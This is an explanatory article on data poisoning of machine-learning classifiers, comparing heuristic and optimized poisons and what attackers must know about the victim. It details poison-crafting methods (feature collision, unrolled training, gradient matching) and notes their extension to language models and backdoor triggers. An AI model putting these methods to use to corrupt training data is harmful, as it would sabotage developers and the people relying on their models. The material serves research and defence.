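# What data poisoners need to know: optimized versus heuristic poisons

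## Data poisoning and what an attacker can know about the victim

Data poisoning is an attack on machine learning in which someone corrupts a model by tampering with its training data. The attacker usually doesn't touch the model itself, but adds or alters some training examples. The developer then trains as normal, and the finished model misbehaves in a way the attacker chose. Each added or altered example is called a poison, and "victim" can mean either the party that trains on the tampered data or the trained model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces data poisoning to a 2006 attack on software that generated signatures of computer worms, followed in 2008 by an attack on spam filters. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, includes Microsoft's chatbot Tay among the cases outside the laboratory. Tay learned from its users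 and picked up offensive statements from them.

Some attackers compute poisons using their own model as a stand-in for the victim's, while others follow a fixed rule or write the poison by hand. A common argument holds that computed poisons require a good guess at how the victim trains, whereas rule-based and handwritten ones require almost none and are therefore the more practical threat. Whether that is right depends a good deal on what "knowing the victim" covers, a notion researchers use surprisingly loosely.

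### How a classifier learns, and where a poison gets in

Suppose an airport wants software to sort photos of luggage into two classes, "safe" and "inspect". *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) illustrates poisoning with a system of this kind. The airport collects tens of thousands of photos, some from its own cameras and some from the web, and people give each one the correct class as its label. The labelled photos are the training data.

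The classifier is a function with millions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Given the pixels of a photo, it returns a score for each class. A loss function turns the scores and the label into a single number that is low when the labelled class scores high, and training is the business of lowering the average loss over all the photos. The tool for this is the gradient, a list with one entry per parameter, which gives how fast the loss rises as that parameter rises. Each training step moves every parameter a little way against its entry. With photos $x_i$, labels $y_i$, classifier $F$, parameters $\theta$ and loss $\mathcal{L}$, one step is

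$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \alpha\,\nabla_\theta\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i,\theta_k),\,y_i\big)$$

where $\alpha$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. (In practice each step averages over a small random batch of photos, not all $N$.)

A poison affects training through that sum. Every photo contributes its own term, so a photo from the attacker moves the parameters in a direction the attacker partly controls. One photo among fifty thousand moves them only slightly, so the attacker has to supply a few whose effects add up to the behaviour they want.

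Attackers can also use gradients. The calculus that gives the effect of a parameter on the loss also gives the effect of a pixel, so someone who has a model can work out which faint changes to a photo would steer training in a chosen direction. But a gradient is specific to one model, and the attacker seldom has the victim's, often because the victim has not trained it yet. Attackers therefore train their own model, called a surrogate, compute the poisons on it, and hope the poisons also work on the victim's model. Poisons that do are said to transfer. Knowledge of the victim helps mainly by letting the attacker build a surrogate that more closely resembles the victim's model.

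The attacker of the luggage classifier might have any of three goals. Availability poisoning, which Cinà and colleagues call "indiscriminate", lowers the classifier's overall accuracy until the airport cannot use it. Targeted poisoning makes the classifier err on a chosen input, such as a photo of the attacker's own suitcase, and leaves its other predictions unchanged. Backdoor poisoning trains the classifier to pass any bag that carries a trigger, such as a yellow sticker, and to treat other bags normally.

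What an attacker must know or control depends on the goal. A targeted attack requires the attacker to choose the input in advance. In a backdoor attack, the attacker need not know which input the model will see, but someone must add the trigger to it, for example by putting a sticker on a bag before a camera films it. NIST describes backdoor attacks as the only attacks in the literature that require control over data at both training and test time.

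### Seven things worth knowing

Suppose the attacker could find out anything about the airport's project. These items could help.

- The features, meaning the quantities that the model reads from its raw input. For the luggage classifier they are pixels, though the attacker may not know how the airport crops or rescales its photos. Elsewhere victims hide features on purpose. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, describe a malware detector that mixes features anyone can compute, such as the system calls a program makes, with undisclosed ones such as reputation scores.
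- The architecture, which is the type of model and its layout: how many layers, how wide, how they connect.
- The parameters. If the airport trains from scratch, starting from random values, the final parameters do not exist when the poisons go in. If it instead downloads a pretrained network and fine-tunes that on its own photos, the attacker may be able to download the same network and start with a very good likeness.
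- The clean training data, or everything in the training set that the attacker did not supply. An attacker might hold all of it, part of it, or merely similar photos.
- The training details: the optimizer and learning rate, the random crops and flips that the victim applies to its photos (data augmentation), the random starting values, the order of the batches, the number of passes over the data.
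- The exact input to be misclassified. Cinà and colleagues add this one themselves, remarking that earlier work had not spelled it out although some attacks depend on it. An attack designed around one photo need not work on another photo of the same class. The attacker knows their own suitcase, of course, but the picture that the airport's camera will take of it is another matter.
- How the victim collects its data: from which sites, how often, who or what assigns the labels, which filters throw examples out. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, name open datasets, web scraping and outside vendors as the places where poisons can enter.

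Published lists are usually shorter. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) lists four items (training data, features, learning algorithm, parameters), and Cinà and colleagues list three (training data, model, test inputs), with the initialization and other training settings included in the model. Neither list includes how the victim collects its data. The omission is understandable because data collection appears in none of the formulas, but a poison that never reaches the training set has no effect, however good the attacker's surrogate is.

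An attacker's knowledge of any one aspect of the victim can also be partial or wrong. Using a surrogate model with one layer too few is a different handicap from knowing nothing about the architecture.

### The FAIL model

Suciu and colleagues complained that earlier papers had defined attackers inconsistently. A "black-box" attacker knew the full feature representation in one paper but saw only the raw data in another. To make the definitions consistent, they proposed describing any attacker along four dimensions, whose initials give the model its name.

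Three of the dimensions measure the attacker's knowledge. *Features* is the subset of features the attacker can read. *Algorithm* is the learning algorithm the attacker uses to craft the poisons, and it may differ from the victim's. *Instances* is the set of labelled training examples available to the attacker, and it may be a subset of the victim's data or only an approximation of it. The fourth dimension, *leverage*, measures the attacker's control and is the subset of features the attacker can change.

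An attacker who has the wrong algorithm or only some of the features builds a surrogate model whose decision boundary differs from the victim's. An attacker with too few training instances finds gaps in the data that the victim's training set doesn't have, crafts poisons to exploit them, and overestimates how well they will work. Low leverage limits how far each poison can shift the victim's decision boundary, so the attacker needs more poisons.

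One application in the paper shows why the features an attacker can read and the features they can change need to be listed separately. The system predicts which software vulnerabilities criminals will exploit, using tweets about each vulnerability and entries in public databases. An attacker can read every database entry but can't alter any of them, though they can post tweets. Their feature knowledge may therefore be complete, but their leverage covers only the features that come from Twitter.

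Separating the dimensions of an attacker's knowledge also makes it possible to measure how much each one matters. Suciu and colleagues tested their targeted attack, StingRay, against an Android malware detector, restricting one dimension at a time. Half of the attacks succeeded when the attacker had full knowledge. The success rate was 33% when the attacker trained the surrogate with a different learning algorithm, and 3% when the surrogate had only a fifth of the features, although 79% of the attacks in the latter case had appeared to succeed on the surrogate itself. Describing an attacker only as "missing some knowledge" would cover both restricted cases, even though their success rates differ about tenfold.

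FAIL's dimensions do not match the seven items one for one. Its algorithm dimension combines architecture, parameters and training details. That is too coarse for neural networks, where an attacker can easily know the architecture without knowing the augmentation. FAIL has no dimension for the exact target input, because Suciu and colleagues assume the attacker can read the target's features. They treat the number of poisons separately, as a budget constraint, and address labelling and delivery for each application individually.

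The longer technical report version of the paper (2018) applies its attacker model to earlier attacks. For each attack, it checks whether the threat model states a limit along each dimension and whether the experiments test that limit. A threat model that omits a dimension makes an implicit assumption about it. For instance, one well-known attack on trained models specifies complete knowledge of the model and its parameters but never discusses knowledge of features. The same two checks are useful for any poisoning result.

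### White-box, grey-box, black-box

Most papers nonetheless describe attackers as white-box, black-box or grey-box. A white-box attacker knows everything, a black-box attacker knows almost nothing, and a grey-box attacker is somewhere in between. In FAIL terms, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of features, algorithm and instances. The usual definitions of the three terms leave out leverage. Suciu and colleagues define the terms under the algorithm dimension, though they apply "black-box" to the case where the information is public, which looks like a slip. They also use "white-box" more broadly for the baseline attacker in their experiments, who is unrestricted on all four dimensions.

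Even the definition of a white-box attacker varies. NIST's white-box attacker knows the training data, the architecture and the hyperparameters (the settings of the training run). *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) adds the value of every parameter at each training iteration, which even the victim doesn't know in advance, and holds the order of the examples fixed. That is reasonable for a paper that aims to prove guarantees against the worst case. The *Gradient Shaping* paper requires only that its white-box attacker know the four items "at least partially".

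In the middle the usage scatters badly:

- Geiping and colleagues call their setting grey-box because the attacker knows the architecture but not the initialization, the batching or the augmentation.
- In *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience* (2020), a paper on linear regression, the grey-box attacker lacks the training set but has another with the same distribution. A footnote concedes that there are many types of grey-box attack and that this one is the paper's own.
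- *A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning* (2022) reserves grey-box for an attacker who has either the training algorithm, parameters included, or the labelled data. With neither, the attack is black-box.
- In *PACOL* (2023), on models that learn one task after another, the black-box attacker has no access to the parameters, the architecture or the exact training data, but does hold auxiliary data sampled from the same task and trains a surrogate on it. NIST gives access to such data as a typical *grey*-box assumption.
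- *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) speaks of "limited knowledge" for an attacker who knows the training data, the features, the model and the objective, and is ignorant only of the victim's defence. Most other papers would call that white-box.

Cinà and colleagues acknowledge that transfer attacks are called black-box even though they assume partial knowledge of the data or the model. Two experiments labeled "black-box" may therefore differ on most of the seven items, so anyone comparing them has to check the items.

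### Control, computing power and access

People often confuse three other things with an attacker's knowledge. The first two determine what an attacker can do with a given amount of knowledge, and the third, access to the running model, can provide more.

An attacker's control covers how many examples they can place in the training set, how much they can alter each one, and whether they choose the labels. NIST lists control over training data and control over labels as capabilities, separately from knowledge. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) also treats the visibility of label changes and the attacker's knowledge as independent dimensions. An attack is clean-label if each poisoned example's label looks correct to a human inspector, and dirty-label if the label is wrong for the content.

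An attacker who doesn't control the labels may still be able to predict them by knowing how the training data is collected. Suciu and colleagues tested this with Android apps. They took benign apps, added entries such as permissions copied from a malicious one, and submitted the results to VirusTotal, which scans files with many antivirus engines. The detector they were attacking took its training labels from this service. Of the 11,847 altered apps whose originals VirusTotal still rated benign, 10,536 were also rated benign, so an attacker who expected that label would have been right nearly nine times in ten.

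The computing power an attack needs is separate from what the attacker knows about the victim. Geiping and colleagues estimate that an earlier attack, MetaPoison, required computation equivalent to 8,893 passes over the training data, because it used an ensemble of 24 surrogate models and repeatedly simulated training steps. Their own method needs a pretrained network plus computation on the order of one pass. The saving came from a better algorithm, since neither attacker had the victim's parameters. Cinà and colleagues observe that triggers also take little computation because they don't have to be optimized, though the attack may be weaker and easier to detect.

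An attacker may also have access to the deployed model, which usually means being able to send it inputs and see its outputs. Zhao and colleagues describe such queries as what a black-box attacker typically does. This description suits attacks on finished models better than it suits poisoning, because poisons must be in place before the victim trains, when there is nothing to query except perhaps an earlier version of the model. A victim that retrains regularly does give the attacker a model to query. But Cinà and colleagues found that most black-box poisoning attacks rely on transfer from surrogate models and use no queries.

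Two extreme attackers show how far knowledge and control can come apart. Imagine an engineer who leaves the airport's contractor with a copy of everything: the photos, the code, the random seed, the finished network. She can calculate exactly what any given poison would do. If she has no way to get a photo into the next training run, she cannot poison anything. (She might disguise her own suitcase so that the finished network misreads it. That is an evasion attack, which leaves the training data alone.)

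A clerk who files photos and their labels in the airport's database could probably get his suitcase classified as safe without knowing what a neural network is. He would photograph the suitcase and file the picture under "safe". Geiping and colleagues note that an unconstrained attacker would do just this, because deep networks can fit arbitrary training data. A victim that lowers its own loss on the mislabelled photo therefore also lowers the attacker's loss. NIST also considers the method effective where the attacker controls the labels. Suciu and colleagues mention it but set it aside because their attacker has no such control.

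The clerk's plan depends on two things he knows. The photos he files end up in the training set, and he knows roughly what the camera will see when his suitcase comes past. He has no use for the architecture, the parameters, the training details or the rest of the photos.

Most published attacks assume an attacker with some knowledge of the victim's model and some control over its training data, and an attacker with less control tends to need more knowledge. In the setting of Geiping and colleagues, the attacker can alter only a small share of the training images, usually less than 1%, and only so slightly that the labels stay correct. The attacker therefore can't use mislabeled images and has to imitate their effect on training with images that look innocent. Computing the necessary changes requires a surrogate, a model that stands in for the victim's, and the attacker needs to know something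 about the victim's model to choose one. If this account is right, optimized poisons demand so much knowledge and computation partly because researchers gave their attackers so little control over the data.

### Two uses of "heuristic"

One word still needs fixing, because the literature uses it in two senses that cut across exactly this distinction.

In principle, an attacker would choose the poisons so that a model trained on them makes the desired mistake. This is an optimization problem with the victim's training, itself an optimization problem, nested inside it. Solving it directly is infeasible for deep networks because the attacker would have to differentiate through the entire training run. Geiping and colleagues therefore use the term "heuristics" for methods that avoid the nested problem. Their main example is feature collision, the method of *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label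 Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018), in which the attacker alters an image until a network's internal representation of it nearly matches that of the target. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022) also calls feature collision a heuristic.

Zhao and colleagues use the term "heuristic-based attacks" differently, for attacks that follow predefined rules, such as stamping a small pattern on some training images and changing their labels. They put feature collision in a different class.

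Zhao and colleagues' usage is the more helpful one for asking what an attacker must know. Feature collision may avoid the nested problem, but the attacker still optimizes every pixel through a network and so needs one whose internal features resemble the victim's. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) calls feature collision reliable on white-box models. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* warns that the collision disappears, and the attack fails, once the victim updates the part of the network that extracts features. That weakness makes feature collision very different from the clerk's attack.

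From here on, a heuristic poison is one that the attacker writes by hand or makes by a fixed rule, with no optimization through a model. For an optimized poison, the attacker computes the content by numerical optimization through a model, usually with gradients. Feature collision produces optimized poisons.

Some methods are hard to classify as optimized or heuristic. Flipping labels at random is heuristic. Cinà and colleagues report that random flips can fall far short of the best choice, that finding the best choice is computationally intractable, and that researchers have devised approximations, which are also called "heuristic". An approximation that relies on a model belongs with the optimized methods. StingRay is harder to classify. Against the malware detector, it picks features to copy by a quick rule, without gradients, but it also tests the resulting poisons on a surrogate model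 and adds more until the surrogate makes the intended mistake. Because it uses a model, it is closer to the optimized poisons, and the drop to 3% when the attacker lacked most of the features is consistent with that.

These definitions cover only how an attacker makes a poison. A low-knowledge poison is one that works without the attacker knowing the victim's architecture, parameters, clean training data or training details. The definitions don't imply that heuristic poisons are low-knowledge or that optimized ones aren't. A poison optimized on a crude surrogate could work on nearly every victim, and a handmade poison could depend on some setting its maker never thought about. Only experiments can show which poisons need which of the seven items, and optimized poisons are the natural place to start because they depend on a surrogate.

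## How optimized poisons are computed from a surrogate model

An attacker who wants the airport's classifier to pass one particular suitcase has to decide how to alter the few photos they control. They want the alterations that, once the airport has trained on them, leave a model that labels the suitcase "safe". Geiping and colleagues state the problem like this, for a single target photo:

$$\min_{\Delta\in\mathcal{C}}\;\mathcal{L}\big(F(x^t,\theta(\Delta)),\,y^{\text{adv}}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\theta(\Delta)\in\arg\min_{\theta}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta),\,y_i\big)$$

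The classifier $F$, the loss $\mathcal{L}$, the parameters $\theta$ and the $N$ labelled photos $(x_i, y_i)$ are the same as before. The new symbols are these:

- $x^t$ is the target, the photo that the attacker wants misclassified, and $y^{\text{adv}}$ is the label the attacker wants it to get.
- $\Delta_i$ is the change the attacker makes to the pixels of photo $i$.
- $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of permitted changes. The attacker can alter only $P$ of the photos, so $\Delta_i$ is zero for the rest, and no pixel value may move by more than a bound $\varepsilon$. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, papers often set $\varepsilon$ to 8 or 16.
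- $\theta(\Delta)$ stands for the parameters that the victim ends up with after training on the altered photos.

The expression on the left is the adversarial loss, which the attacker wants to lower, and the one on the right is the ordinary training loss, which the victim lowers. The attacker can influence $\theta$ only through $\Delta$. This is a bilevel problem because one minimization sits inside another. The attack is clean-label because the attacker leaves the labels $y_i$ unchanged and keeps $\Delta$ within the bound $\varepsilon$.

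The formula includes several things a poisoner would want to know about the victim. $F$ is the architecture, the $x_i$ are mostly clean training data, and $x^t$ is the exact input to be misclassified. The training details are implicit in "arg min". For a simple model such as logistic regression, training has essentially one end point. A deep network has a great many, and where it stops depends on the random starting values and the order of the batches. *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) points out that the attacker knows neither. The attacker therefore needs a low adversarial loss on average over those random choices, which is a somewhat different problem from the one in the formula.

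### Differentiating through training

To improve a poison by gradient descent, the attacker must know how the adversarial loss responds to each pixel of the poison. But the poison doesn't appear in the adversarial loss. It acts only by changing the parameters, so the chain rule gives a product:

$$\nabla_{\Delta}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}=\left(\frac{\partial\,\theta(\Delta)}{\partial\Delta}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_{\theta}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$$

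The factor $\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is an ordinary gradient, which any machine-learning library can compute quickly. The other factor measures how every parameter of the trained model would change if one pixel in one training photo were slightly brighter. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) identifies computing this second factor as the main difficulty.

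Small models with a single minimum allow a shortcut. The gradient of the training loss is zero at the end of training, and it must still be zero after a slight change to the poison. Differentiating that condition gives a system of linear equations for the missing factor. Solving the system directly means inverting a matrix with one row and one column per parameter, so memory grows with the square of the number of parameters and time with the cube. A network with ten million parameters would need a matrix of $10^{14}$ entries. Iterative methods avoid building the matrix but still require the victim's training to reach its minimum almost exactly, which doesn't happen with deep networks.

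The attacker could instead treat training as one long calculation and trace it backwards, which requires the parameters at every step. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, note that the most direct version would need to store terabytes even for a toy classifier of handwritten digits. Muñoz-González and colleagues avoided this storage by recovering each earlier set of parameters from the later one and by cutting training short. Their spam and malware experiments used 100 training examples and a network with one hidden layer of ten neurons, and they traced back 200 steps. According to Huang and colleagues, the method does not work on deep networks.

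Researchers therefore called the exact problem intractable for deep learning for some years, until Engstrom and colleagues' algorithm, REPLAY, made it more tractable. REPLAY saves a few intermediate states and reruns stretches of training to recover the others. With $T$ training steps and a constant $k$ that the user chooses, it stores on the order of $k\log_k T$ states and runs the training $1+\log_k T$ times. For $T = 10{,}000$ and $k = 10$, it stores roughly 40 states instead of 10,000 but needs five training runs. Engstrom and colleagues report exact gradients for models with billions of parameters.

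Engstrom and colleagues also used the method for poisoning, to lower a classifier's overall accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photos in ten classes with 50,000 for training, their poisons lowered accuracy from 92% to 78%, while the best earlier attack had lowered it only to 91%. The attacker is assumed to have the training set and know the victim's learning algorithm. Rerunning a stretch of training reproduces it only if the data order, the augmentation and every other random choice stay fixed. Ordinary training also didn't work with the method, because its gradients were often infinite and generally unhelpful. Engstrom and colleagues first had to modify the network and its training, for instance by moving the normalization layers and scaling down the output. An attacker can make these changes to a surrogate but not to the victim, so the two then differ. Computing power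 has become much less of an obstacle since 2020, but the exact method still requires more knowledge than the earlier approximations.

### Feature collision

Feature collision, the method of *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, computes poisons without modeling the victim's training. It relies on a common shortcut in industry, in which a developer with few photos downloads a network that someone else has trained on a large collection, freezes every layer except the last, and trains only that one. The frozen layers act as a fixed function $f$ that turns a photo into a list of numbers. These numbers are also called features, but they are internal to the network, unlike the input features of the FAIL model. The last layer divides the feature space with flat boundaries, so if a poison has almost the same features as the target, the layer can hardly separate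 them and will probably give the target whatever label it learns for the poison.

The attacker picks a base photo $b$ that truly belongs to the desired class, say a harmless bag, and computes the poison $p$ from it:

$$p=\arg\min_{x}\;\|f(x)-f(x^t)\|_2^2+\beta\,\|x-b\|_2^2$$

The term with $f$ pulls the poison's features towards the target's. The term with $\beta$ keeps the poison's pixels close to the base photo, so that a person would still label the poison as a harmless bag. The algorithm starts from $b$ and alternates between a gradient step on the pixels that reduces the distance in feature space and a step that moves the pixels part of the way back towards $b$.

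Each of those gradient steps passes through $f$, so the attacker needs the architecture and parameters of the victim's feature extractor, plus the target photo. The attacker doesn't need the victim's clean training data or learning rate. *Poison Frogs!* argues that an attacker could realistically know the extractor without knowing the training data, because many developers build on the same few public networks.

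Where the assumption holds, the attack is highly effective. The paper describes 1,099 trials on a classifier of dogs and fish built on a frozen public network. Each trial had a different target, and a single poison was enough every time. The paper warns against expecting this success rate in general. The last layer had more adjustable weights (2,048) than there were training photos (1,801), so it could fit any labels, including the poison's.

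Once the victim retrains all the layers, $f$ is no longer fixed. A single poison then failed because retraining changed the early layers. Plots of the features showed the poison moving back among the photos of its own class while the target stayed where it was. *Poison Frogs!* explains that the poison had exploited imperfections in those layers, and that training on a correctly labelled poison repairs them.

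To get around this, the attacker made 50 poisons from different base photos and blended a copy of the target into each at 30% opacity. With this "watermark", about 60% of attempts to get a bird classified as a dog succeeded. The victim's training still started from pretrained parameters that the attacker also had. When Huang and colleagues tried feature collision on networks trained from random starting values, it never succeeded.

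*Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* notes that until 2019 researchers had demonstrated clean-label attacks only with complete knowledge of the victim's model. Its own method loosens the geometry. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, write it as a search for several poisons whose features surround the target's, so that the target is a weighted average of them:

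$$f(x^t)\approx\sum_{j}c_j\,f(x^{(j)}),\qquad c_j\ge 0,\quad\sum_j c_j=1$$

The region that a linear last layer assigns to one class is convex, so any weighted average of points inside it also lies inside. If the poisons enclose the target in feature space and the victim learns to put them all in the class of the base photos, it must also put the target in that class. The attacker therefore needs the poisons to enclose the target as a group, rather than each land on it, and can optimize for that on several surrogates at once. The method still assumes that the victim's features behave broadly like the surrogates' features.

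### Unrolled training

Huang and colleagues put the victim's training back into the calculation, but only two steps of it at a time. Their attacker takes a partly trained surrogate with parameters $\theta_0$ and simulates what would happen next if the poisons $X_p$ were in the training set along with the clean photos $X_c$:

$$U(\theta)=\theta-\alpha\,\nabla_{\theta}\,\mathcal{L}(\theta;\,X_c,X_p)$$

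$U$ is one training step on the mixture, with $\mathcal{L}$ as the training loss over both sets of photos. Two such steps lead from $\theta_0$ to $U(U(\theta_0))$, and the attacker then adjusts the poisons:

$$X_p\;\leftarrow\;X_p-\eta\,\nabla_{X_p}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}\big(U(U(\theta_0))\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate of the simulated training and $\eta$ sets how far each update moves the poisons. Differentiating back through both simulated steps, called unrolling, shows which pixel changes would lower the adversarial loss after those steps.

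Huang and colleagues give several reasons why two steps are enough, even though they put a complete training run at around 100,000. Under mild conditions, the error from stopping early shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, so the first few capture most of the gradient. Numerical errors also accumulate as the number of steps grows. And the attacker doesn't need an exact gradient for one particular training run, since the victim's run will be different.

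That last reason mattered in practice. Poisons that Huang and colleagues computed on a single surrogate overfitted to that network at that stage of its training, and failed to steer a freshly initialized one. *Pick Your Poison* (2026), which is about choosing sets of poisons to attack language models, connects this kind of failure with Goodhart's law. An optimizer working on a surrogate tends to find solutions that score better on the surrogate than on the real target. StingRay fits this pattern well, since it looked far more successful on its surrogate than it was against the malware detector.

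*MetaPoison* addresses this by using many surrogates. The attacker trains 24 copies of the network from different random starts, stopping each at a different point in training. In each round, the attacker simulates two training steps on every copy, averages the 24 adversarial losses, and adjusts the poisons once to lower the average. Each copy then trains for one more pass over clean data, and any copy that reaches the end of its allotted training restarts from new random values. The attacker repeats this for 60 rounds, so the poisons are adjusted against networks from many random starts and at every stage of training.

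So the attacker doesn't need to know the victim's starting values or batch order, because the poisons have to work for a broad sample of both. Computation has taken the place of knowledge. The same trick doesn't remove everything, though. The simulated steps include $X_c$, so the attacker needs the clean training data or a good imitation of it, and they also presuppose an architecture and a learning rate. (The poisons may still work when these are somewhat off, but the method has to assume something.)

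When the surrogate's architecture matched the victim's and 1% of CIFAR-10 was poisoned, between 40% and 90% of attacks succeeded on networks trained from scratch, depending on the architecture and the pair of classes. Huang and colleagues also plotted the features after fine-tuning a pretrained network and found that the poisons had not collided with the target. Some other mechanism was moving the target across the decision boundary, and they doubt that it has a simple explanation.

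Because the attacker's goal is written as an explicit loss, the attacker can replace it with a different one. In one variation, the poisons come from the target's own class and push the target out of it, much as people might submit doctored photos of themselves to a face-recognition system to avoid being identified later. With 10% of the training set poisoned, this worked on every victim when the target was a bird and on 95% when it was an aeroplane. Feature collision can't be used for this goal because it only brings two photos together in feature space.

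### Gradient matching

Geiping and colleagues begin from the training step itself. The victim moves the parameters against the gradient of the training loss. If the poisons' share of that gradient points the same way as the gradient of the adversarial loss, then each step the victim takes to fit the poisons also brings the target closer to the wrong label. The attacker would like to have

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathcal{L}\big(F(x^t,\theta),y^{\text{adv}}\big)\;\approx\;\frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\nabla_\theta\,\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta),y_i\big)$$

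at every $\theta$ that the victim's training passes through. This is too much to ask, partly because gradients differ enormously in size between early and late training. Geiping and colleagues therefore match only the direction, and only at one $\theta$, that of a surrogate already trained on clean data. Write $g_t$ for the target's gradient on the left and $g_p$ for the sum of the poisons' gradients. The attacker minimizes

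$$\mathcal{B}(\Delta,\theta)=1-\frac{\langle g_t,\,g_p\rangle}{\|g_t\|\,\|g_p\|}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions, so $\mathcal{B}$ ranges from 0 (aligned) to 2 (opposed).

The algorithm, which the paper calls poison brewing, goes as follows:

1. The attacker takes the trained surrogate and leaves its parameters alone from then on.
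2. They choose $P$ training photos that already carry the label $y^{\text{adv}}$ and give each a small random change within the bound $\varepsilon$.
3. At each step they shift, crop and perhaps flip the poisons at random, as a victim's data augmentation might, and compute $\mathcal{B}$.
4. They adjust the pixels to lower $\mathcal{B}$ and trim any change that exceeds $\varepsilon$.
5. After 250 steps they start over from new random changes. Out of eight such attempts they keep the set of poisons with the lowest $\mathcal{B}$.

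The paper also proves why this can work under certain conditions. If the victim uses plain gradient descent with small enough steps, and the training gradient keeps a positive cosine with the adversarial gradient, then the adversarial loss falls at every step, even though the victim never computes it. The proof is sound, but the assumption about the cosine is strong, because the attacker has arranged the alignment at one setting of the parameters and the victim passes through thousands of others. Geiping and colleagues checked it by measuring the cosine during a training run. The cosine stayed positive to the end in the poisoned network. In a network trained on clean data it turned negative after the early phase, as expected, since ordinary training teaches the network the target's correct class.

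The attacker needs to know less than with *MetaPoison*. The method doesn't simulate training steps, so its formula includes the poisons but not the clean photos. The attacker needs only the architecture, a trained surrogate and the target. However, in the experiments on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photos, the surrogates were public networks already trained on clean ImageNet, and the victims trained on ImageNet too. The attacker never handled the full training set, but the surrogate had learned from it. These experiments therefore don't show how well the method works when the surrogate has learned from other data.

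Gradient matching takes far less computation than *MetaPoison*. *MetaPoison* took only about six GPU-hours to make 500 poisons for CIFAR-10, but every simulated step processes the clean photos as well as the poisons, for each of 24 surrogates, so the computation grows with the size of the victim's dataset. Geiping and colleagues estimate that poisoning ImageNet this way would take over 500 GPU-days. Gradient matching did it in under four GPU-hours, at least 3,000 times less. Nobody ran the 500-day version, and the four hours exclude training the surrogate, which the attacker could download, but neither caveat changes the comparison much. With 0.05% of the photos poisoned and $\varepsilon = 8$, gradient matching succeeded in 80% of trials on a network trained from scratch with the same architecture as the surrogate.

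Researchers have since applied gradient matching to language models. Text is harder to optimize because it comes in discrete units, so a word cannot be changed by 3% the way a pixel can be brightened by 3%. *Winter Soldier* (2025) handles this by optimizing over probabilities for each unit of text, for which gradients exist. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026) also matches gradients on a language model. Its attacker cannot get the victim's parameters when making the poisons and so uses a surrogate with the same architecture, much as in the image work.

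The table sets out what each calculation takes as input. An attacker may guess some of these inputs wrongly and still succeed.

| | Feature collision | Unrolled training | Gradient matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | That of the feature extractor | Needed for the surrogates | Needed for the surrogate |
| Parameters | Those of the victim's feature extractor | Not needed; 24 surrogates stand in | Not needed; one trained surrogate stands in |
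| Clean training data | Not used | Used in every simulated step | Used only to train the surrogate |
| Training details | Not used, but the extractor must stay nearly fixed | A learning rate and batch size; starting values and batch order average out | Not used, apart from random augmentation |
| Target photo | Needed | Needed | Needed |

### Why disguise creates a need for knowledge

Each of these attacks computes a substitute for the target photo, which the attacker already has. If the attacker could add that photo to the training set under the label $y^{\text{adv}}$, its gradient would be $\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(F(x^t,\theta),y^{\text{adv}})$, which is the adversarial gradient itself. The cosine similarity between the two gradients would be 1 for every architecture and every setting of the parameters, so the attacker would have nothing to optimize and would not need a surrogate model.

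Geiping and colleagues also consider a single poison and a single target, with no limit on how much the poison's pixels may change. Gradient matching then becomes the problem of reconstructing an image from its gradient, which earlier work had shown can be done. Without a limit on pixel changes, an optimizer would therefore tend to produce a copy of the target image with the attacker's chosen label.

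A small example with invented numbers shows what disguise changes. Take logistic regression on fixed features. A photo with feature vector $z$ gets the score $w\cdot z$, where $w$ are the weights that training adjusts, and the model turns that score into a probability $q$ for the attacker's label. The gradient of the loss for an example carrying that label is

$$\nabla_w\mathcal{L}=-(1-q)\,z$$

The factor $1-q$ is positive, so it affects the gradient's length but not its direction, and it cancels in the cosine. If the target and the poison both carry the attacker's label, the cosine between their gradients therefore equals the cosine between their feature vectors, whatever the weights are.

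Suppose the target's features are $(1, 0)$, and the attacker has optimized a poison until its features on the surrogate are $(0.9, 0.1)$. On the victim's network, the same poison has features $(0.1, 0.9)$.

| Training example with the attacker's label | Cosine with the target's gradient, surrogate | Cosine with the target's gradient, victim |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised poison | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| The target itself | 1 | 1 |

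The alignment falls almost to zero for the disguised poison. For the mislabelled target, it would stay at 1 even if the victim's network gave the target completely different features, because the poison and the target are the same photo and any network gives them the same features.

If the weights start at zero, then $q$ is one half, and one training step on an example with features $z$ adds $\tfrac{1}{2}\alpha z$ to the weights. On the surrogate, the disguised poison raises the target's score by $0.45\alpha$, nearly as much as the $0.5\alpha$ that the mislabelled target would give. On the victim, it raises the score by only $0.05\alpha$. The attacker would need nine such poisons to get the increase they expected from one, while clean photos that resemble the target push its score down.

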